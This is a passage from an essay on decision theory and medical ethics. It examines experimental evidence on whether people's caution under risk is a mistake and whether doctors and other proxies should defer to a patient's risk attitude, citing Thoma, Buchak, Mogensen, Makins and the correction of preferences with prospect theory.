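*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments, with over 4,000 people, that tested understanding more directly. In the main one, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning 30 dollars. The sure sum was always one dollar above or below the gamble's average payout, for example 14 or 16 dollars against a 50% chance of 30. Participants took the sure sum about three quarters of the time, whereas a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. By Rabin's reasoning, a flattening utility curve can't plausibly explain their caution over such small stakes.

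Just before each choice, two thirds of the participants had to write down how likely each result was and what it would pay. They made mistakes in 11% of these descriptions when the options were real gambles. People who had described the gamble correctly took the sure sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had made a mistake. If people were cautious because they misread the odds or the prizes, those who made mistakes should have taken the sure sum more often.

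Bernheim and colleagues also built riskless versions, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount but the participant had to work out that amount from a formula. They varied how clearly participants could see that there was no risk. In one experiment with 1,200 people, they copied the way Oprea displayed his tasks. The table shows how often people chose the sure sum over a real gamble, and how often they chose the corresponding option when there was no risk. Someone who always took the option with the higher average would score 50% in both columns.

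| Version | Real gamble | No risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants chose first and described the options later | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Written reminder that there was no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's display | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's display with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's display, participants with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

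Caution about real gambles hardly varies from row to row, while the apparent caution in riskless tasks shrinks as it becomes clearer that they involve no risk. In the main experiment, people who described a riskless option as a gamble chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. Much of the apparent caution in the riskless tasks therefore seems to have been ordinary caution from people who thought they were gambling. Bernheim and colleagues also cite a separate experiment by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, which used a similar reminder and had a similar result.

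The experiments found the same contrast for a relative of the Allais choices. If we cut both the chance of the sure sum and the chance of the 30 dollars to a fifth, expected utility theory says that nobody's preference should change. In the main experiment, people chose the safer option 15 to 17 percentage points less often after the cut. Among people with no comprehension errors in the experiment with Oprea's display, the shift was 16 points for real gambles and zero for riskless ones. (A risk function of p² wouldn't produce this shift, since squaring both chances leaves their ratio the same for any common cut, but other risk functions would.)

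Some of the remaining "caution" in the riskless tasks had a different source. A few people calculated the payments correctly but chose the smaller one, and they tended to favour whichever option had needed no calculation. They may have doubted their arithmetic. If so, the task did involve a risk for them, because they could have got the sum wrong, and avoiding that risk was ordinary caution.

These results don't directly refute Oprea, who studied the fourfold pattern and loss aversion by asking people to price gambles. Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small sums by asking people to choose between two options. The written descriptions also miss some errors. In the riskless tasks, which always have a right answer, people who had filled in the description correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices, and the proportion could easily be higher for real gambles. But the steady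 preference for a sure thing is much closer to the patient's attitude than the fourfold pattern is, and in these experiments it persisted after every improvement in understanding.

Self-doubt is a poor test of error. Oprea found that people who thought they might have chosen badly showed stronger patterns. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, more confident people were more cautious. People who rated their confidence in a choice between gambles below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43% of the time, and the rest took it 78% of the time. The bolder group's low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that boldness is a mistake, because people can doubt a choice just because it is risky. When the researchers asked a new group of 600 people why they weren't fully confident, the leading reason in half of the risky choices was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. A top-rated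 reason suggested a flaw in how the person had decided for only 22% of the choices.

### Choices that people take back

If a person withdraws a choice when she sees what is wrong with it, she is judging it by her own standard. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which of several general principles, including principles of expected utility theory, they wanted their choices to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. Whenever a choice broke a principle they had accepted, they could change the choice, give up the principle or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices. Oprea counts this as direct evidence that people want to follow expected utility theory but fail because lotteries are complex.

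In another paper he cites, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball apply the method to retirement saving. They asked students to make hypothetical investment choices, pointed out where the answers conflicted with simple principles, and let the students reconsider. The revised answers were generally more consistent. Retirement saving is closer than a 25-dollar lottery to the cases that matter for doctors and officials, though the students had no actual savings at stake.

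A person who has just endorsed a principle may change her choice because she feels the experimenter expects consistency. Allowing her to reject the principle instead of changing her choice reduces this pressure but may not remove it, since a general rule tends to look more authoritative than a feeling about one gamble. The order of the steps may also matter, because someone who first considered why she wanted the guaranteed million in the Allais choices might be slower to accept a principle under which she should ignore the guarantee.

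Even a sincere revision can make someone more cautious. Maurice could make his Allais choices consistent this way, so the number of people who become consistent doesn't show whether they became more or less cautious. Someone who obeys every principle of expected utility theory can also turn down risky investments for the rest of her life, if her utility curve flattens quickly enough. So these experiments support the claim that some combinations of choices are mistakes by people's own standards, but they give much less support to the claim that caution is such a mistake.

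Practice raises a similar difficulty. Oprea cites studies in which the Allais pattern and caution over small stakes decline or disappear as people gain experience with lotteries. This could be learning, but someone who plays many rounds may also pool them, as Samuelson's colleague did with his hundred bets. Her choices can then come closer to maximizing the average payoff without any change in her attitude to risk. To isolate learning, an experimenter would have to give people practice and then offer a single gamble that they couldn't pool with the others.

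### A steady trait and unsteady measurements

If risk attitudes are values or settled policies, a person should show roughly the same attitude from one occasion to the next. In lottery tasks, people often don't. In Oprea's data, changing how people were asked for a price altered their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

In a study published in 2017, the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires about themselves, reports of how often they did risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. The self-reports correlated fairly well with one another and remained stable when some participants repeated them about six months later. Results from the behavioural tasks correlated poorly, both with the self-reports and with each other.

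Disagreement between lottery tasks doesn't show that people have no real attitude to risk, because two poor measurements of the same attitude will also disagree. If only 30% of the variation in each task's scores reflects the attitude and the rest is independent noise, two tasks that measure the same attitude will have a correlation of 0.3. Such noise gives a doctor or an economist a reason not to rely on a lottery task, but it doesn't show that a person's caution is a mistake.

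The stability of the self-reports fits both the desire view and the third-component view. Frey and colleagues found a general tendency to take risks and narrower tendencies for particular kinds of risk, which doesn't fit neatly with either a single risk function for everything or a completely separate attitude to each good. The self-reports may also be stable because a person is consistently anxious or pessimistic, or because she repeats a description of herself ("I'm a careful person") that doesn't match what she does.

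### How much of the caution is error?

How much of people's caution also appears without risk depends on the pattern and on how well people understood the task. The share of the fourfold pattern that Oprea could reproduce without risk ranges from 82% among better-paid students to 97% in his online sample, and the median deviation in the mirrors almost vanishes among people who made no comprehension errors. We can measure the plain preference for a sure sum by how far each column in Bernheim and colleagues' table lies above 50%. When participants had the least help, the excess was 14 points without risk and 26 with it, so the first was a little over half the second. With Oprea's display and a reminder, the excess was 3 points without risk and 26 with it, or about an eighth. Among people with no comprehension errors, there was no excess without risk.

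The true share of error could be higher or lower than these proportions. They are too high if people misread a riskless task as a gamble and applied their real attitude to risk to it. They may be too low if risk makes a problem harder to think about, and so causes mistakes with lotteries that people wouldn't make with mirrors. Oprea points to experiments by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which bidders made a common error about 20 percentage points less often when the task contained no uncertainty.

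Guesswork seems to explain much of the fourfold pattern but little of the ordinary preference for a sure thing among people who understand their options. That preference may still involve the mistake Thoma describes, judging small bets one at a time. None of the tests of understanding would detect this mistake, because a participant can describe one gamble perfectly and still make it.

Experiments also can't show that an informed person has the wrong degree of caution. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish between misunderstanding the options, failing to find the best one, and having the wrong objectives. They doubt that any evidence could establish the last. They argue that if someone knows everything relevant about sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth the harm, we can't prove her wrong by repeating facts she already accepts. The same applies to a patient who knows the odds,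 has thought about them, and still asks for Treatment 1.

She is also less likely to be guessing than the participants in these studies. They made dozens of quick decisions about sums of around 25 or 30 dollars, usually with a one-in-five chance that any of them would count. A patient makes one decision about years of her life, often over days and with people to ask. Illness and fear may cloud her judgment in ways that no online experiment reproduces, so she could also be wrong about the odds. But a doctor would have to find that out from her, because how often other people make mistakes when pricing boxes of money is weak evidence about what she has understood.

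## When should someone who chooses for another adopt that person's risk attitude?

Suppose a doctor has talked to the cautious patient and found no mistake. She still wants the certain loss of 2 years (Treatment 1) rather than the 10% chance of losing 18 (Treatment 2). Then she falls unconscious, and he has to choose for her, though he would take the gamble himself. They agree about the odds and about how much each outcome matters, so telling him to respect her values and use the right figures doesn't settle what he should do.

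In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma distinguishes three policies he could follow:

- *Permissive*: he may use any rational risk attitude, including his own, so both treatments are open to him.
- *Required*: he must use one particular attitude, whatever he or the patient thinks. If it is neutrality, every patient in her position gets Treatment 2. If it is strong caution, every such patient gets Treatment 1.
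- *Deferential*: he must use the patient's own attitude if he can find out what it is. This patient gets Treatment 1, and a risk-neutral patient gets Treatment 2.

If only one risk attitude is rational, the permissive policy is a version of the required one. The deferential policy is still a separate option, because a doctor can defer to a patient's caution even if he considers it irrational.

Intuition doesn't settle which policy is right. Buchak thinks people ordinarily feel bound to defer to a person's risk attitude when they know it, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than for oneself. Behaviour isn't much help either. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found little relation between what people choose for others and what they predict those others would choose. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for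 themselves, and sometimes bolder. Thoma observes that only the permissive policy avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their duties when they take risks for others, but this is a weak argument for the policy because people do regularly fail in their duties.

### Why defer at all?

Thoma asks why anyone should defer to a patient's wishes when no risk is involved, and whether the same reasons apply to the patient's attitude to risk.

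One reason to defer to a person's attitude to risk is that doing so is good for her. Some philosophers think that getting what she wants is what makes her life go well. Others think only that her wishes are the best available evidence of what would be good for her. Another reason is respect for her autonomy, since her life is hers to direct. This reason applies most clearly to a proxy making a decision she would normally make herself, especially if she has left instructions. An official who decides which treatments to fund isn't anyone's proxy, but a liberal state is supposed to stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and deferring to their values is one way to do that.

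Thoma considers only views on which more than one risk attitude is rational. The table's last column adds the case in which the patient's caution is a mistake.

| Reason to defer | Caution is a desire about risk | Caution is a way of pursuing her ends | Caution is a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is good for her | Applies | Seems to lapse | Counts against deferring |
| It respects her autonomy | Applies | Depends on whether her caution matters morally | May still apply, especially if she left instructions |
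| The state should be neutral | Applies | Unclear | Lapses, since neutrality doesn't cover errors |

The desire view makes deference easy to justify, since giving the patient Treatment 1 is then the same kind of decision as letting her recover at home because she dislikes hospitals. A doctor who thinks that only health matters will not be persuaded, but he will also give no weight to most of her other wishes.

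The appeal to her good is harder to defend on the third-component view, because a doctor who picks Treatment 2 is still pursuing the years of life she wants, though in a way she wouldn't have chosen. He already knows what she values and what the odds are, so he learns from her preference for Treatment 1 only how she goes about getting what she values, which isn't evidence about what would be good for her.

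### Can a gamble be good for someone?

In this argument, the patient's good depends on what she ends up with, but the doctor can only give her a gamble. Thoma cites work from 2017 in which Buchak holds that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest. If so, Treatment 1 is in the cautious patient's interest, and a doctor who cares about her good has a reason to defer after all.

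More recently, Buchak and the philosopher Jacob Nebel have developed an account that removes this reason. As Thoma reports it, when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for a person, whatever her own attitude is. A risk-neutral person would prefer Treatment 2 and a moderately cautious person would prefer Treatment 1, so neither is determinately better for the patient. Treatment 2 would be determinately better if it instead carried a 1% chance of losing 3 years. Even someone with r(p) = p³ would treat that risk as equivalent to losing about a month, and every reasonable person would prefer it to losing 2 years.

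If Nebel and Buchak are right, the doctor can't appeal to the patient's good to choose between the original treatments, and Buchak's belief in deference needs other support. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reaches the same conclusion with an example. Afryea and Beom-seok value money alike and are equally cautious. Someone else has to choose between two schemes, E and F, and one ticket drawn from a hundred will decide what each of them receives. The last column gives scores calculated with r(p) = p² and the utilities from the Allais choices (0 for nothing, 1 for one million dollars and 2 for five million).

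| Scheme | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing | 0.9901 |
| E | Beom-seok | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 0.0121 |
| F | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1.0000 |
| F | Beom-seok | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing | 0.0200 |

Both of them prefer F. But whichever ticket wins, the two schemes pay out exactly the same sums and at most swap who gets which. Anyone who cares only about how well people end up, and treats everyone alike, has no reason to choose F. So if he ought to choose it, that must be because he owes Afryea and Beom-seok some respect for their own ways of choosing. (The argument assumes that risk attitudes aren't desires. If Afryea values a guarantee for its own sake, F gives her something that E doesn't.)

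Pettigrew replies that a person who wants only the best results still has to use some risk function. Wanting the best results doesn't determine which one, so he should use one he can justify to the people affected, which he can construct from their own risk attitudes. Mogensen answers that someone who cared only about good results would conclude that no reasonable risk function has priority over the others, even if it reflects the attitudes of the people affected. For a doctor with a single patient, that amounts to the permissive policy.

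When a choice affects several people, deferring to their risk attitudes can also mean choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse overall. Suppose scheme E paid Afryea and Beom-seok an extra dollar each, whichever ticket won. Both would still prefer F, although E would now be certain to have the better overall result. Thoma reports that several theorists have proved conflicts of this sort. Bradley, in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, shows that quite weak conditions of rationality and benevolence force an impartial observer to be neutral about uncertainty. That supports the required policy for officials who choose for many people, which is striking because Bradley co-authored the desire view. The conflict doesn't arise for a doctor with one patient, because nobody else's gains can offset the patient's losses.

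### The lettuce and the shy client

If risk attitudes are instrumental, the case for deferring to one patient rests mainly on autonomy. Thoma tests this argument with the example of a shopper who, faced with two equally good lettuces, always takes the one on the left. His habit is a rational way to get a lettuce, but a friend who shops for him has no reason to follow it and does nothing disrespectful by taking the one on the right.

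The lettuce example doesn't show that we can ignore a person's caution, because the two cases differ. The shopper regards the lettuces as equally good and doesn't mind which one he gets. The patient would give up as much as 3.42 years to avoid Treatment 2, so if she woke up to find that the doctor had chosen it, she would feel entitled to complain.

The patient's complaint would be that the doctor put his judgment in place of hers, which resembles a common complaint about paternalism. Mogensen draws on the philosopher Daniel Groll's account, on which I act paternalistically if I act for your sake but don't treat your will as authoritative about what to do for you. Most paternalists think they know better, but a doctor who accepts the third-component view admits that the patient's caution is as reasonable as his own attitude. Mogensen thinks this makes it even harder for him to justify replacing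 her attitude with his.

But nobody treats another person's will as authoritative about everything, as the lettuce example shows, so we still need to know why it should be authoritative about how cautious to be. Thoma considers two suggestions. Risk attitudes may be character traits important to a person's identity, or they may be states of the will, as Murray and Buchak hold.

Even if a person's risk attitude is part of their character, it doesn't follow that someone choosing for them should adopt it. Shyness may be central to who a man is, but a lawyer he hires to negotiate for him doesn't have to negotiate shyly, and he may have hired her because she isn't shy. Likewise, a doctor can respect a patient who is timid about risk without being timid when choosing for her.

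The appeal to the will is more promising, because people often honour the decisions of someone who can no longer carry them out. Thoma's doubt is about why a person should stick to her own policies. On Michael Bratman's account, she should do so because she aims to govern herself, and that aim doesn't obviously give a reason to someone acting for her. The policy also gives her fund manager clear instructions only if it covers what happens to her savings, whoever manages them. "I don't take chances with my savings" may mean that, or it may be a rule only about what she does herself.

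Thoma's more general worry is that people may not want others to copy their instrumental attitudes. Almost everyone wants a proxy to pursue their ends, but a cautious person may be content, or even relieved, if her proxy is more daring than she is. In that case, overriding her caution hardly seems disrespectful.

### Being more careful with other people's lives

Bovens thinks a decision-maker may depart from the risk attitude of the person he is choosing for, but only by choosing more cautiously. This holds even if that person is ideally rational and fully informed. The decision-maker will feel responsible if things go badly, and can legitimately say, in the words Thoma quotes, that he cannot let such outcomes "happen on my watch". On this view, a doctor may give Treatment 1 to a patient who would have picked Treatment 2.

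Some doctors do seem to behave like this. For *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018) interviewed a representative sample of 1,568 French general practitioners by telephone and asked them to rate their willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. The GPs were markedly more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients'. In *Risk taking propensity*, Mackay, Clark and colleagues found a similar contrast in bowel surgery, where the join between two pieces of bowel sometimes leaks. Surgeons can protect the join with a temporary diverting ileostomy, an opening in the abdomen that keeps waste away from it. The surgeons were generally more willing to take risks than patients or nurses, but they judged the ileostomy to be in the patient's interest at a significantly lower risk of a leak. Mackay and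 colleagues suggest this may be because surgeons feel personally responsible when a leak occurs.

These findings fit Bovens's description of the decision-maker's feelings, but they don't settle whether a patient should have to live with an ileostomy she wouldn't have chosen, partly because her surgeon would feel dreadful about a leak. Thoma points out that the natural way to allow for a decision-maker's distress is to count it among the bad outcomes. But a surgeon who counted his own distress would no longer be choosing purely on the patient's behalf. Bovens must therefore mean that the fittingness of these feelings shows that the decision-maker is entitled to choose the risk attitude.

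But if a decision-maker is allowed to be more cautious than the patient, it seems he should also be allowed to be bolder. Thoma imagines a decision-maker who says, of someone badly off, that he can't let her lose her only chance of a decent life on his watch. His sense of responsibility is as real as that of the surgeon who dreads a leak. Bovens's argument therefore supports the permissive policy better than it supports his own more limited claim.

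### When nobody knows how cautious the person is

Doctors often have to treat people whose attitude to risk they can't discover. Buchak's *Risk Principle*, which Mogensen quotes, requires a decision-maker to use the person's own attitude if he knows it, and otherwise to assume that the person has the most cautious attitude "within reason".

By "within reason" Buchak means something narrower than "rational". Her theory counts r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ as rational, but a doctor needn't assume that his patient might be as cautious as that. She suggests that it is reasonable to care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not a great deal more. This means that r(0.5) is about 1/6, so that the halves get weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If we assume that r(p) is a power of p, the power is about 2.58, and the score of Treatment 2 is:

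$$-18 + 0.9^{2.58} \times 18 \approx -4.3$$

A doctor who follows the rule will therefore give a stranger Treatment 1. He would do the same even if she were certain to lose 4 years with Treatment 1, more than twice the average loss from Treatment 2.

Buchak justifies this by an asymmetry. She thinks no reasonable patient could fault her doctor for being too cautious, within reason, but a patient could fault him for being too bold. Thoma notes that Buchak doesn't explain, in her 2017 defence of the rule, why the asymmetry holds. A risk-neutral patient who lost 4 years for certain, when a treatment with a 90% chance of no loss was available, might well find fault with her doctor. Although he didn't expose her to a danger she hadn't accepted, he did impose a loss she hadn't accepted.

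Buchak has since offered a different justification, which treats a risky choice for one person as a question of fairness among her possible future selves. If we think of the patient as ten possible patients, one loses 18 years under Treatment 2 and the other nine lose nothing. Under Treatment 1, all ten lose 2 years. Many people who would give priority to the worst-off of ten actual patients will find Treatment 1 attractive for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect, because only one of the ten possible patients will ever exist, and before the treatment she could gain from the gamble as well as lose.

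Thoma also asks why, if the doctor owes something to the worst-off possible patient, that obligation should disappear once he learns that the actual patient likes taking risks. In the abstract of a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) again argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. She now derives from this connection a general schema that applies whether or not the person's risk attitude is known, and whose details can be filled in several ways. Anyone defending such a schema would at least have to address Thoma's question, since the same considerations of fairness would apply in both cases.

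Other philosophers disagree about how the patient's circumstances should affect the default. Thoma cites Hecht, who thinks a decision-maker may take risks for someone in a desperate position if the gamble could lift her to a minimally decent life. If the safe option guarantees that she stays destitute, she can hardly want that guarantee. Jonker thinks people's vulnerability gives development agencies especially strong reasons to be cautious with them. The two views may be compatible, since a destitute family can be so close to both a minimally decent life and ruin that a gamble could lead to either.

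Future people are the largest group whose attitudes nobody knows. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, argues that climate policy should give extra weight to the worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones. Pettigrew has argued that, under a refined version of this rule and some apparently reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently cautious person who wanted to maximise total welfare should prefer voluntary human extinction, because humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong. Mogensen replies that respect for people's risk attitudes can't support this conclusion. Respecting those attitudes means asking how good a gamble is for each person by her own standards, and that question has no answer for someone who will exist only if the gamble turns out one way. If he is right, the Risk Principle gives much less guidance about the distant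 future than either Buchak or Pettigrew supposes.

### Makins's argument for the endorsed attitude

Makins gives the most developed argument that doctors should defer to their patients' risk attitudes, and he tries not to rely on any particular view of what risk attitudes are. He starts from the principle that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. The two usual justifications for this principle are autonomy and beneficence (the duty to promote the patient's well-being), and he argues that both also support deferring to patients about risk.

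If respect for autonomy means trying to make the decision the patient would have made, the doctor has to consider her risk attitude, because it partly determines what she would have decided. If beneficence requires him to satisfy her preferences, either because well-being consists in satisfying them or because they are good evidence of it, he should consider her preferences about risky treatments as well as those about outcomes. Makins sees no reason to treat the two kinds of preference differently.

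Supporters of the third-component view will see a reason why a doctor needn't adopt a patient's risk attitude, and Makins himself states it. If risk attitudes aren't desires or values, they may be just part of how a person makes decisions, like her reliance on gut instinct, which a doctor needn't copy.

Makins also describes two cases in which he thinks it would be deeply mistaken for a doctor to simply adopt the patient's attitude to risk. In one, the patient always plays safe with her health but dislikes this about herself, because she can see that she never takes the risks needed to get certain benefits. In the other, the patient is a habitual gambler who takes risks in every part of life, including medicine, and wishes that he didn't.

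He concludes that doctors should defer to the *endorsed risk attitude*, the one a person wants to have on reflection. Suppose the overcautious patient has r(p) = p² but wishes she were risk-neutral. She would choose Treatment 1 on her actual attitude but Treatment 2 on the one she endorses. Now suppose the reluctant gambler has r(p) = √p, also wishes he were risk-neutral, and would lose only one year with Treatment 1. He would choose Treatment 2, which he rates at −0.92, but it scores −1.8 on the attitude he endorses, so the doctor should give him Treatment 1.

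Makins supports the change with accounts of autonomy and well-being that philosophers had developed for other reasons. Gerald Dworkin, for example, describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Peter Railton holds that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want. These accounts explain why a smoker who is trying to quit isn't better off when he gets the cigarette he craves. And if preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, the ones she has examined should be at least as reliable as the ones she hasn't.

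Makins thinks the change also answers the objection about styles of deciding. Even if risk attitudes aren't desires, people can have desires *about* their risk attitudes, and doctors already have reason to defer to desires. If this argument works, the doctor can defer to the patient's caution without first settling whether that caution is a desire or a policy.

The answer is ingenious, but wanting to have a certain attitude is different from wanting other people to use it on one's behalf. A mountaineer may be proud of her boldness and still expect her surgeon to be careful. Someone can even endorse deciding by gut instinct without expecting her doctor to rely on his. If a patient wants the people who act for her to be as careful as she is, Makins's argument gives her doctor a clear reason to be that careful, whatever kind of state her caution is. If the doctor knows only that she is content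 with being cautious, Thoma's worry about instrumental attitudes remains.

Makins also leaves open what doctors should do if a patient's attitude is irrational. People have a right to make unwise medical decisions for themselves, but he doesn't claim to have shown that others must make unwise decisions for them. So his argument applies whether the desire view or the third-component view is right, but it may not apply if caution is a mistake.

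### The objections of 2023

Several commentaries published alongside Makins's article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* question whether doctors could find out which attitude a patient endorses. Debrabander (2023), in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, points out that Makins presents his proposal as workable as well as right, which assumes that doctors can reliably identify their patients' attitudes to risk. Other critics add that a patient may never have mentioned wanting to be more cautious, may be unwilling to discuss it, or may be unconscious.

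Makins pointed to the many methods that financial planners, consultants and government departments use to measure attitudes to risk. A more recent study, *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, gives some support to his optimism. It reports that patients, carers and staff in acute care could discuss risk meaningfully in a structured way and use the information to make decisions. But their tolerance for risk was generally lower in decisions about health than about money, so a doctor shouldn't just borrow a financial planner's questionnaire. Asking patients which risks they would take is also different from asking which risks they wish they were willing to take.

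Critics also asked where the reflection should stop. The overcautious patient wishes she were bolder, but she might also wish she could accept her caution. If her wishes about her risk attitude outrank the attitude itself, her wishes about those wishes should presumably outrank them too, and the theory has no rule for which level is final. Makins could answer that the doctor should follow the view she settles on after thinking it through, however many steps that takes. This is enough for most people, who don't have wishes about their wishes, but it doesn't help the doctor choose for someone who is still undecided.

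A related objection is that Makins's proposal is more paternalistic than it looks. Most people have probably never considered what attitude to risk they would like to have. If only endorsed attitudes count as autonomous, patients who haven't done so have no autonomous attitude for a doctor to respect, and the doctor is free to substitute another. The obvious fix is to presume that patients endorse their ordinary attitude unless they have given some sign that they don't.

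That presumption also fits the distinction Kelley (2023) draws, in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, between people who endorse their risk attitude and people who want to change it. Kelley agrees that the usual reasons for deference may extend to people who endorse their attitude, but finds this less clear for people who want a different one. In practice, Makins's proposal differs from simple deference only for people who want to change their attitude.

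A doctor has good reason to hesitate before acting on the risk attitude a patient wishes she had. An overcautious patient may want to become braver by her own efforts without wanting a doctor to act as if she already were, just as a man can wish he were an early riser without wanting his flatmate to wake him at five. If the doctor gives her the riskier Treatment 2 while she is unconscious, he gives her something she would have refused an hour earlier, and he would have had to accept that refusal. To justify the choice, he would need some evidence that she wanted help in overcoming her caution, such as a request to her family not to let her "always take the safe way out".

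Other commentators thought Makins defers too much. The commentary *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) criticises him for ignoring the possibility of an objective measure of health that could conflict with what a patient prefers. Its author accepts that preferences should always guide clinical decisions but doesn't think a doctor should try to decide as if he were the patient. This is a fair challenge to anyone who identifies well-being with getting what one wants. It has less force against Makins's alternative suggestion that preferences are only evidence of well-being, because evidence can be outweighed. But an objective measure of health wouldn't settle the choice between the two treatments. Even if the doctor knew how many years would be lost under each outcome, he would have to decide how to weigh a small chance of losing many years against the certainty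 of losing a few.

Medical law and professional norms also limit how far a doctor can defer to a patient's risk attitude. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) explains that British doctors are supposed to make decisions with their patients, but first draw up a list of clinically appropriate options. On that reading, a patient's risk attitude would mainly affect which options the doctor puts on the list. Courts have given some weight to patients' willingness to run risks. The UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery* required doctors to tell patients about material risks, and according to *Ten years on*, some later judgments allow a doctor to consider whether the particular patient was prepared to tolerate such a risk.

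The examples in those judgments aren't clearly about risk attitudes, however. One is a patient who bears pain unusually well, and another is a mother who places great value on a vaginal birth. How these people value the outcomes can explain both examples, even if they are no more willing to take risks than anyone else. A court could therefore protect both of them without taking a view on the cautious patient.

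Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, worries that deference to a patient's risk attitude could cut conversations short, especially in mental health care. A doctor who has labelled a patient "risk-averse" may stop asking what she is afraid of. Her caution might depend on a bad experience with an earlier treatment, or on having nobody to look after her if things go wrong, either of which the doctor could address. Tumilty favours an understanding of autonomy that gives more weight to a person's relationships. On this understanding, helping a patient work out what she wants is part of respecting her autonomy.

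In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) replies to commentators who ask whether his view defers too much or too little, and how doctors could apply it when risk attitudes are so hard to discover. He describes the first question as a familiar tension in any theory that connects preferences with well-being or autonomy. If the theory ties these too closely to a person's actual preferences, it has to accept preferences that seem obviously bad for her. The critics who worry about hidden paternalism point to the opposite danger, that a doctor may end up serving an idealised patient instead of the actual one.

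Obsessive-compulsive disorder illustrates both dangers. Many people with the disorder judge their own checking or washing to be excessive, so they seem to be examples of Makins's overcautious patient, and a doctor who followed his proposal might set their caution aside. But research on how people with the disorder handle risk has produced conflicting results. They may be unusually cautious only when the odds are unknown, in which case telling them the odds clearly might be enough. It is also unclear how far, if at all, their attitudes to risk are irrational. A woman who wishes she didn't check the stove ten times a night may still endorse her preference for the safer operation, so her doctor would need to know that she wants to be rid of that preference too before setting it aside.

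## What happens when economists correct people's risk attitudes for them?

A doctor can look for the risk attitude a patient endorses only if he can ask her, or somebody who knows her, what she wants. Sometimes he has only a questionnaire. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. She once answered a survey about which gambles with her health she would take, but no set of utilities would make all her answers maximize expected utility. Some economists think the physician can still work out what she values by correcting her answers for the biases that psychologists have found in choices under risk. They think he should then pick the treatment with the highest expected utility.

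### Finding the utilities behind a choice

The method for correcting risk attitudes comes from Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. Analysts often measure how bad an illness is for someone by asking about gambles. In the *probability equivalence method*, or standard gamble, they follow von Neumann and Morgenstern and ask what chance of a better outcome would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome. In the *certainty equivalence method*, they fix the gamble and ask which sure outcome would be just as good. Both methods would give the same utilities if people maximised expected utility, but real people's answers differ systematically between the two.

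Prospect theory can explain why. Suppose a woman has at most 20 years to live and values each year equally. On a scale from 0 (immediate death) to 1 (the full 20 years), 8.4 years then have a utility of 0.42. According to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's standard 1992 estimates, she gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42 and counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains.

- An analyst asks which sure number of years would be as good as an even chance of 20 years or immediate death. She says 8.4. If he assumes that she weighs the chance at 0.5, he will give 8.4 years a utility of 0.50.
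- He then asks what chance of 20 years would be as good as a sure 8.4. She now thinks of the 8.4 years as already hers and of death as a loss, so she holds out for a chance of about 70%. He will give the same 8.4 years a utility of 0.70.

Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that prospect theory describes her answers and solve for the utility that would produce them, which here is 0.42 with both methods. In their experiment, corrections of this kind removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

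Economists who correct people's risk attitudes use prospect theory to describe how people choose and expected utility theory to decide how they should choose. When giving advice, they therefore keep the person's utilities, which they regard as the person's own, and discard the decision weights and loss aversion, which they regard as biases.

### A reversed choice

Consider a patient with a chronic condition who is indifferent between living with it and a treatment with a 90% chance of cure and a 10% chance of death. If cure has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, her condition has an uncorrected utility of 0.90. The 1992 weighting function for gains is:

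$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

This gives a 90% chance a weight of about 0.71. If we ignore loss aversion for simplicity, the corrected utility of her condition is therefore also about 0.71. By this measure, the illness is nearly three times as bad for her as it is by the uncorrected one.

Suppose the only treatment her doctor can offer has an 85% chance of curing her. Its expected utility is 0.85, which is more than 0.71, so an adviser who uses the corrected figures will recommend it. The patient refuses, because by her own weighting the treatment is worth only about 0.65.

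| Chance of cure | Patient's weight | Patient's own choice | Corrected advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.79 | Accept | Accept |
| 90% | 0.71 | Indifferent | Accept |
| 85% | 0.65 | Refuse | Accept |
| 75% | 0.57 | Refuse | Accept |
| 65% | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |

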